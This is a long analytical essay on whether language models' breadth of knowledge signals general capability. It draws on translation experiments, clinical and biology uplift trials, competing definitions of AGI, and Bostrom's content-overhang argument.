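The comparison in which the model beat the linguist is weak, because it used only 50 short sentences in each direction and the linguist may have learned from the test sentences along the way. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) make both points in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, and also test which part of the book helped the model translate. They separated the book's translated examples and word pairs, about 18,000 words, from its explanations of grammar, about 81,000 words. They gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, and scored its translations with a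 version of chrF that also takes account of word order.

| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| A separate word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book but account for most of the gain. Adding the explanations raised the score for translation into Kalamang by 3.6 points and didn't raise the score for translation into English. The 3.6-point increase fell to 0.7 when the researchers presented the examples with a word-by-word gloss. They found that scores depended mainly on how many of the words in the test sentences appeared somewhere in the prompt.

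Gemini did more than look words up, though little of what it added came from the grammar lessons. A simple program that replaced each word with its dictionary equivalent scored 18.9 translating into Kalamang and 18.2 into English, about ten points less than Gemini scored with only a word list.

Aycock and colleagues found that models can still make some use of grammar. Gemini was best at telling real Kalamang sentences from ones with the words in the wrong order when it had the examples plus a list of the language's grammatical features, such as its word order, which the researchers took from a database. For translation, they suggest that models learn more from examples alone than from examples with explanations, whereas people usually benefit from the explanations.

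In later translation experiments, models mostly did better with example sentences than with grammar books. Hus and Anastasopoulos (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 16 languages, and Shaw and colleagues report that in all but three cases it did better with only a dictionary and translated sentences than with the full grammar book. Shaw and colleagues also found example sentences more useful in their own test on Kanuri, a language of northeast Nigeria and neighbouring countries. A 373-page grammar was better than nothing but didn't work well alone, and native speakers found the models better at conveying meaning than at writing natural Kanuri.

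Models do learn something from explanations. In *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025) used a cipher to turn French and Latin into languages that no model could have seen, while keeping their regular word endings. GPT-4o mini could learn a rule from an explanation, but did so less well as the rules became more complex. Training it on worked examples helped with the disguised French but carried over poorly to the disguised Latin. In *Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu* (2026), removing grammar notes from a longer prompt cut GPT-4o's grammatical accuracy in Tulu, a language of southern India, from 82% to 58%, and a Llama model's from 78% to 70%. Tulu has far more speakers than Kalamang, so the notes may have helped the models use something they already knew.

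The most useful later result comes from *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues, 2026), which trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B. One was trained to reproduce reference translations. The other produced its own translations and was rewarded according to their chrF scores. Both had dictionary entries, example sentences and, where available, grammar passages in the prompt. The researchers tested them on varieties of Romansh, a Swiss language, that had been in the training data, and on five unrelated languages that had not.

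| Training | Romansh varieties seen in training | Average of five unseen languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 18 |
| Reproducing reference translations | 60 | 9 |
| Reward for its own translations | 52 | 27 |

The copy that learned to reproduce translations became the best at Romansh but worse than the untrained model at four of the five new languages, even with the same help in the prompt. The rewarded copy learned less Romansh but got better at using a dictionary it had never seen. So storing knowledge and using information in the prompt are partly separate skills, and training can improve one while damaging the other. The rewarded copy still scored only 27 out of 100, and larger models may not show the same trade-off. Removing the grammar passages lowered the method's score for translating into Kalamang by 1.5 points, while removing the dictionary lowered it by 8.4. However, the prompts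 included only two short grammar passages, which may not have covered the rule a sentence needed.

### Doctors and patients with a model

In the Kalamang test, researchers chose the material and put it in the prompt. Patients and doctors have to decide what to tell a model, and several trials have measured how well this works.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Half of them could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and the others had only the usual resources. Experts scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a gap that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt written by the researchers, scored 92%.

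In a companion trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) asked 92 doctors what they would do next for the patients in five cases. This time GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points, although they took about two minutes longer over each case. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reviews both trials and warns that their results may differ because of the tasks, the information in the cases or the scoring.

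In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain short medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the people without them.

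These models are old, and the 2026 results are more encouraging. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) reports a benefit in a randomized trial. In an experiment with radiologists, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, the form of the model's advice mattered a lot. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points. A plain answer raised it by 5.0 points and a list of possible diagnoses by 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance.

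### Why the model does better alone

Some of the gap comes from how researchers write their cases. "A 70-year-old man with advanced kidney disease, who takes a diuretic, has had a painful knee for two weeks" is an easy case because someone has already picked out the relevant facts. The man might just type "what can I take for my knee?" Exam questions have the same flaw, and multiple-choice ones also list the possible answers. According to *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, leading models now match or exceed trained doctors on the exams that certify kidney specialists, but most of the research relies on multiple-choice questions.

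The conversations Bean and colleagues recorded show where the rest of the loss occurred. The models mentioned a relevant condition in around 70% of conversations, compared with about 95% when they received the full scenario. Many users had left out important details, and the models didn't always ask for them. Users named a relevant condition in only about a third of cases, so they also didn't use many of the models' correct suggestions. Two people described the symptoms of the same kind of brain bleed in similar words, but the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

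Doctors should be better at describing a case, so their difficulty may lie in how they use the answer. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

A rough calculation shows how much a doctor's score could depend on knowing when to listen to GPT-4. It treats the scores as the share of cases each got right and assumes that doctors and GPT-4 make their mistakes independently. A doctor alone is right in 74 cases out of 100 and GPT-4 in 92. Both are wrong in about 2, so a doctor who could always tell which of them was right would get 98. One who always deferred to GPT-4 would get 92 and one who always ignored it would get 74, while the real doctors who had access to it got 76.

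The doctors had reason not to simply defer to GPT-4, since nobody had told them it would do so well on these cases, and models do invent details. The gain from step-by-step reasoning in the radiology experiment fits this explanation, because a doctor can check a chain of reasoning more easily than a bare answer. The person with the sore knee is worse off, because he may not know enough to check either the reasoning or the answer.

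The two kinds of score bear differently on the argument from precedent. A model that scores 92% on cases it has probably never seen is fitting its answers to the details of each case, which no catalogue can do. The scores of people using models suggest that, in 2024 at least, an ordinary person with a medical question got about as much from a chatbot as from a search engine.

### When the task needs hands

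Even a person who gets a correct answer and believes it may not be able to act on it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work either with language models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone. Both groups started with very little laboratory experience, averaging less than 5 on a 30-point scale. About four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks.

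Another trial that year, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with language models answered over 17% correctly, while those with only the internet answered about 5% correctly. The models helped on every set of problems except one that asked for long written answers.

The simplest explanation for the difference is that a model can write most of the answer to a problem on a screen, while somebody at a laboratory bench has to do the work by hand. A correct description of the method doesn't give a beginner the skill to follow it. But so few people in either group finished the core sequence that the laboratory trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The people with models did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, though those differences could have been due to chance.

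## What breadth of knowledge is evidence of

The gap between what people know and what they can do is usually small, though a beginner with a correct description of a laboratory method may still fail at the bench. When we meet someone who knows a lot about many subjects, we expect them to be good at other things too, and we are often right.

### Why breadth impresses people

Acquiring wide knowledge takes ability. Even a keen reader gets through only a tiny fraction of what people have written, and forgets most of it. Someone who can talk sensibly about both Byzantine tax law and tyre pressures must have understood what she read and connected it with what she already knew, and that skill helps with unrelated tasks. Psychologists put vocabulary and general-knowledge questions in intelligence tests partly because people who do well on them also tend to do well on the puzzles. More generally,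 people who are good at one broad kind of mental task tend to be good at others, a pattern known as the *positive manifold* (Fourati, 2025, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*).

A *likelihood ratio* measures how much an observation should change our minds:

likelihood ratio = chance of the observation if a claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false

odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

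Suppose one person in five is highly capable, so the odds that a stranger is highly capable are 1 to 4. Suppose also that 30% of highly capable people have very broad knowledge, compared with 3% of everyone else. Very broad knowledge is then 10 times as common among highly capable people, so learning that a stranger has it raises the odds to 10 to 4, a probability of about 71%.

Now suppose again that one in five is highly capable, but among machines that hold large amounts of text. Libraries and search engines have very broad knowledge without capability, so breadth is common among the incapable machines. If 80% of those have it, and 84% of the capable ones do, the likelihood ratio is 1.05 and breadth is almost no evidence of capability. The numbers below are all invented, but they show how much the strength of the same evidence can vary.

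| Observation | How often, if capable | How often, if not | Ratio | Chance of capability, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person has very broad knowledge | 30% | 3% | 10 | 71% |
| A machine that holds text has very broad knowledge | 84% | 80% | 1.05 | 21% |
| A machine solves a problem that nobody had solved | 5% | 0.1% | 50 | 93% |

A likelihood ratio near 1 barely changes the odds. A thermometer stuck at 37 degrees shows the same number whether or not the patient has a fever, so a nurse who notices the fault ignores the reading rather than concluding that the patient is well. Breadth would count against a machine only if the ratio were below 1, meaning that broad knowledge was more common among incapable machines than capable ones, and libraries give us no reason to think it is.

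The third row shows a better source of evidence. A store can't return a solution that nobody has written down, so few incapable systems would produce one. The Erdős conjectures that GPT-6 Astra settled are therefore much stronger evidence of its capability than any number of correct answers about Byzantium.

The second row also depends on which machines we compare. Among language models alone, breadth may be stronger evidence, because the same training tends to improve many abilities at once. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies that found AI systems' abilities to be highly correlated with the amount of computing used in the first stage of their training. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work.) If the ratio among language models were 3, breadth would raise the 20% to 43%.

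That would be a reason to expect the broader of two models to be more capable, but a poor reason to rank either against a person. It would also be a weaker reason if developers trained for knowledge and reasoning separately, which they can do. In the Romansh experiment, one of the two copies of Qwen3-4B learned more Romansh than the other and became worse at using a dictionary for a language it had never seen.

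### Strange intelligence

The ratio of 10 comes from long experience with humans. Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that people are wrong to apply such expectations to machines. They think an IQ test measures, at best, something that goes along with one kind of cognitive capacity in humans, so a machine's high score needn't go along with anything else.

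They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and count it as more general the wider the range of goals and environments. They reject what they call the linear model, which ranks all intelligent things on one scale from chess programs through humans to superintelligence. Nobody has an agreed list of goals and environments, or an agreed way to weigh them, so two about equally plausible formulas might give the same system very different scores.

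An intelligence is *familiar* to the extent that it works as ours does. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be *strange*, combining superhuman strengths with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes within the same subject. For example, researchers can change an image so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that recognised the original mislabels the altered version. Critics have taken this as proof that such programs understand nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel point to later experiments which found that the programs respond consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. People also fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes that as proof that they lack general intelligence.

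Their rule therefore applies to enthusiasts and sceptics alike. Neither excellent results on one kind of task nor a bizarre failure shows whether a model has wide ability. Llama 3.1's very poor results on the disguised block puzzles were good evidence about how it had solved the ordinary ones, but it would have been a mistake to conclude from the puzzles alone that it couldn't plan a journey.

The rule is a sensible default but would be too strong as a permanent ban. Researchers learned that vocabulary correlates with puzzle-solving by testing many people on both, and they can do the same with language models. The correlations that Hendrycks and colleagues cite are a start. Finding a link in humans doesn't justify assuming it exists in machines until someone has measured it there.

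Chilson and Schwitzgebel list Google's search engine as narrow AI, alongside the chess computer Deep Blue. Google can find pages on almost any subject, but finding pages is its only task. Breadth of subjects is therefore different from breadth of tasks, and people who argue about whether AI is "general" often confuse the two.

### The exchange in *Nature*

In February 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen published a comment article in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They argued that current language models have general intelligence by any reasonable standard that individual people also meet.

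Erika Johnson, who described the article for the University of California, explains that its four authors look for breadth and depth. By breadth they mean ability in several domains, including mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and by depth they mean strong performance within each. A library can't do mathematics or write a story, so it has no breadth in this sense. The comparison with libraries doesn't refute their argument, because they don't infer ability from the number of subjects a model knows about.

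They arrange their evidence in three tiers:

- At the level of the Turing test, a system has basic literacy and can hold an adequate conversation. In one such test in 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.
- At the expert level, it can win a gold medal at an olympiad, solve problems at PhD level in several fields, and reason competently about practical and creative matters.
- At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries. Hardly any people do this, so Chen and colleagues don't require it.

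They think the best models have reached the expert level. They say that we judge other people's intelligence from their words and actions, without looking inside their heads, and that evidence accumulates even though no single test is conclusive. According to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, they add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we already have for models.

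That last remark is true, but it needn't show that we are biased against machines. An observation with a ratio of 10 is substantial evidence about a person, but the same observation about a machine, with a ratio near 1, is almost no evidence, so it is reasonable to ask a machine for more evidence or a different kind. The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a similar point in a comment on the Daily Nous post. A shopper in a grocery can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If she learned that many people had been making convincing fake fruit, and that some might be on the shelves, a glance would no longer be enough. Maudlin thinks it is equally relevant whether a human being or a computer produced a given answer.

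Maudlin goes further and holds that outputs alone could never establish intelligence, because a large enough lookup table could produce them. This is Ned Block's argument, which is good as a point of logic but less relevant to real models, since nobody could build the table.

How much evidence accumulates across tests depends on how independent the tests are. Suppose a model passes a hundred exams and each pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.05. If the passes were independent, the ratios would multiply to 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130, which would be very strong evidence. But if the answers to all hundred exams are on the web, and the model trained on the web, that explains every pass, and a hundred passes are little more evidence than one. Passing exams that need different abilities gives much stronger combined evidence, so the range of tasks in the expert tier matters more than the range of subjects.

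In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, say that "general intelligence" originally meant flexible competence that carries over to new situations. They say that success on a fixed set of tests doesn't show this, since developers can train on the tests or on similar material. In medicine, for example, some models kept giving correct answers when researchers removed information the models should have needed, and then became unreliable after small changes to the questions. The three made their argument in a short reply in *Nature* and at greater length online.

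They also argue that the same behaviour can have different causes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen, but nobody credits the pigeons with flexible reasoning. In a study of news sources, language models often agreed with people about which were reliable. When there was little evidence, however, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models gave confident verdicts.

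These are good reasons to distrust any one benchmark. They are less persuasive against Chen and colleagues' whole case, because a pigeon that sorts photographs can do little else, whereas one language model can write a contract, correct a program and solve an olympiad problem. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite economic studies, including an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Slow gains could mean that the models can't do the work, or that firms take time to reorganise.

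In their reply, Quattrociocchi and colleagues discounted AI solutions to Erdős problems because some of the problems were obscure and the solutions recombined known techniques. Astra has since proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture, which experts had known about since 1962. Obscurity can't explain that proof, though the point about recombination may still hold.

### How one definition scores breadth

Marcus is also one of the more than thirty people who wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which takes a different approach from the *Nature* article. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and skilled in its thinking as a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of human test results. Each of ten abilities is worth 10 points, and a system with all 100 points is an AGI.

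| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on the spot | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues split general knowledge into common sense, science, social science, history and culture, each worth 2 points out of 100. They include only what most well-educated people have come across, such as the aims of the Congress of Vienna, so a model earns nothing extra for knowing Byzantine tax law. This builds the likelihood-ratio argument into the scoring rule, because superhuman breadth counts for no more than ordinary breadth and can never contribute more than a tenth of the total.

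The table also shows that by 2023, tests of general knowledge could detect little further progress. GPT-4 scored 8 out of 10 for general knowledge and zero for on-the-spot reasoning, which means solving new problems that habit and memory can't solve. GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4 overall, but only one of those points came from general knowledge, so quizzes would have missed nearly all of the improvement. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and newer models would probably score higher.

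*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) equates the general-knowledge score with what psychologists call *crystallized* ability, meaning accumulated knowledge, rather than *fluid* ability, the capacity to reason about new problems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) examines the whole definition and credits it with fixing the ten abilities in advance, so that a developer can't pick only the favourable ones. The paper adds that breadth in this definition means covering all ten abilities, and doesn't require a system to cope with unfamiliar conditions.

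Under older definitions of AGI, having knowledge was not enough. *AGI*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, quotes a 1997 definition that covers systems able to "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge". A library holds general knowledge but can do none of these things without people.

Hendrycks and colleagues say a system shows a "capability contortion" when it uses a strength in one ability to cover a weakness in another, and looking facts up on the web is one of their examples. In their view, relying on web search hides two faults in a language model. The model can't reliably recall what it has learned, so it may describe a campaign by Napoleon in South Africa that never happened. It also has no lasting memory of its own experiences, such as what a user told it last week, and a web search can't supply that.

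The objection about lasting memory seems the stronger of the two. People look things up all the time, and an employer wouldn't fault an accountant for checking a tax table, but would object to one who forgot every client overnight. Whether to count the search engine depends on what we want to know. Hendrycks and colleagues leave it out because they want to measure the mind without its tools.

### Karpathy's cognitive core

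Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on AI for driving, proposed a *cognitive core* in 2025. This would be a model with perhaps a few billion weights that gives up encyclopedic knowledge in exchange for capability. It might recognise William the Conqueror's name without knowing when he died, and by design it would look up the date when needed.

By a rough calculation, a core with 3 billion weights could memorise about 1.35 GB, at 3.6 bits per weight. English Wikipedia is about 30 GB of plain text, and would still be about 2.5 GB if compressed as much as Chinchilla compressed it. So the core couldn't hold Wikipedia, let alone the rest of the web, and its weights would also have to store everything it needed for reasoning.

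Karpathy told Dwarkesh Patel that models may rely too much on their stored knowledge, which makes them worse at anything that departs from what is on the internet. He also thinks that people's poor memories may help them, because people who can't memorise the details have to find the general pattern. This idea has some support from the small models that began to learn reusable patterns only once they could memorise no more.

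If somebody built a good cognitive core, it would have capability without breadth, the reverse of a library. It would know less than many graduates but might be able to do far more, so anyone who judged it by a quiz would badly underrate it.

But looking things up also takes knowledge. In the search for the clock-loving curator, a model could recognise bees as a poor clue only if it had stored the fact that many retired people keep them. A pharmacist who has never heard that diuretics matter to the kidneys won't think to check them. Nobody yet knows how little a model can store and still look up the right things. Karpathy's own example depends on the core at least recognising William's name.

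### Can breadth make up for a weakness?

Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, asked in 2025 whether language models' other strengths, such as their superhuman breadth, could make up for their slow learning. He noted that a teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while self-driving cars have needed millions. He suspected that breadth was hiding this weakness. The models of the time often solved hard mathematics problems by knowing an obscure theorem or by working at length, and he wasn't sure this would carry over to work where no theorem helps. Breadth might still be enough, since experienced professionals also rely on knowledge as their quick thinking fades, and they often do very well.

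Whether broad knowledge can make up for a weak ability to use it depends on how the two combine. We can score each, with 10 for an educated person, and compare the results of adding the scores, multiplying them, and taking the lower one.

| System | Knowledge | Ability to use it | Sum | Product | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educated person | 10 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 10 |
| Library with nobody in it | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
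| Broad model, weak ability | 100 | 1 | 101 | 100 | 1 |
| Broad model, moderate ability | 100 | 5 | 105 | 500 | 5 |

Adding breadth and ability gives the library five times the person's score, which is absurd, while multiplying them correctly gives it zero. The other rows are harder to judge. When we multiply, a model that knows ten times as much as the person matches her score with a tenth of her ability, and scores five times as high with half her ability. When we take the lower of the two scores, breadth never makes up for a lack of ability.

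Newman's question probably has no single answer, because it depends on the task. Knowing ten times as many papers can make up for a good deal of slowness in finding a possible link between two diseases, since the number of possible pairs of papers grows about a hundredfold. But knowing every textbook won't much help someone run a laboratory for a year if they can't learn from last month's failures.

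Fourati shows how much the choice matters for the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published. They add the ten scores, so a high mark in mathematics can cancel a zero in memory. Fourati objects that a person with such a gap would struggle badly, and he prefers averages that punish unevenness. One of these is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root:

arithmetic mean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) ÷ 10

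geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₁₀)^(1/10)

Using an earlier version of GPT-5's scores, Fourati gets an arithmetic mean of 58% and a geometric mean of 16%. Strictly, the geometric mean should be zero, because GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, but Fourati replaces that score with a millionth of full marks to get a usable answer. The result depends heavily on this choice, since a thousandth would give 31%. The 16% therefore doesn't measure how close GPT-5 was to a person, but the formula does show which improvement would matter most. Raising the memory score from 0 to 30% would add 3 points to the arithmetic mean and lift the geometric mean from 16% to about 55%.

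Fourati's preferred score averages over a range of such rules and comes to 24%. He notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of Chollet's grid puzzles, where versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. One model's results on one kind of puzzle are weak support for preferring the 24% score, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel would say that such puzzles aren't the standard for everything else.

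Hendrycks and colleagues agree that their total can mislead. They give the example of a system that scores 90 points in total but zero for storing memories, which would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten scores as well as the sum. They also compare the mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, which fits the lower-score rule better than the addition they use.

### The content overhang

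If knowledge and the ability to use it multiply, more knowledge adds almost nothing while that ability is close to zero. Once the ability begins to grow, a large stock of knowledge makes every improvement worth more, which people who dismiss breadth can easily miss when making forecasts. In the table, raising ability from 1 to 5 adds 4 points under the additive rule and 400 under the multiplicative one.

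Bostrom described a version of this in *Superintelligence* (2014), in which he considered how fast a machine might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He put the question as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose the effort stays at 10 units a month. If recalcitrance falls from 5 to 1, progress speeds up from 2 units a month to 10. One thing that could lower recalcitrance is a *content overhang*, a stock of ready-made material, such as the internet, that is nearly useless to a machine until it can read about as well as a person. The machine can then take in much of the material at once.

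Language models took in a large part of the web before they could reason well about it, as GPT-4's 8 points for general knowledge and 0 for reasoning suggest. Bostrom expected a different order, but some of the jump he predicted has already happened, as the sudden breadth that impresses people. The pattern he described can still occur in reverse, with better reasoning arriving after the knowledge. A person who becomes better at reasoning must still study law before she can apply that skill to it, whereas a model whose reasoning improves already has material on law, chemistry and bridge-building.

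There is some evidence that a better reader gets more from the same store. In the BrowseComp-Plus tests, changing the reader affected scores far more than enlarging the store did. The result on non-sofic groups is consistent with this, since Astra had to know two papers and also see how they fit together.

Breadth of knowledge doesn't imply that a sudden leap in capability is coming. A model's reasoning may improve faster in mathematics, where a computer can check each attempt, than in law, which has no comparable check. Many tasks also require information that no library contains, such as the result of a trial that nobody has run, and broader knowledge doesn't shorten the trial.

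So forecasters can go wrong by giving breadth too much weight or too little. Those who take it as a sign of ability will expect capable AI sooner than the evidence supports. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this concern about systems whose search tools and long prompts hide their missing memory. Forecasters who have learned to ignore breadth may assume that a model with better reasoning will need years to become useful in each new field, when it may already know most of what the field has published.

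Some of the overhang also remains unread. A model's weights contain only a small part of what it trained on, so a more capable model can go back to the same pages with a search engine and find more in them. Much writing has never been on the web. Many of the Library of Congress's manuscripts exist only on paper, and a model can't learn from those until somebody scans them.
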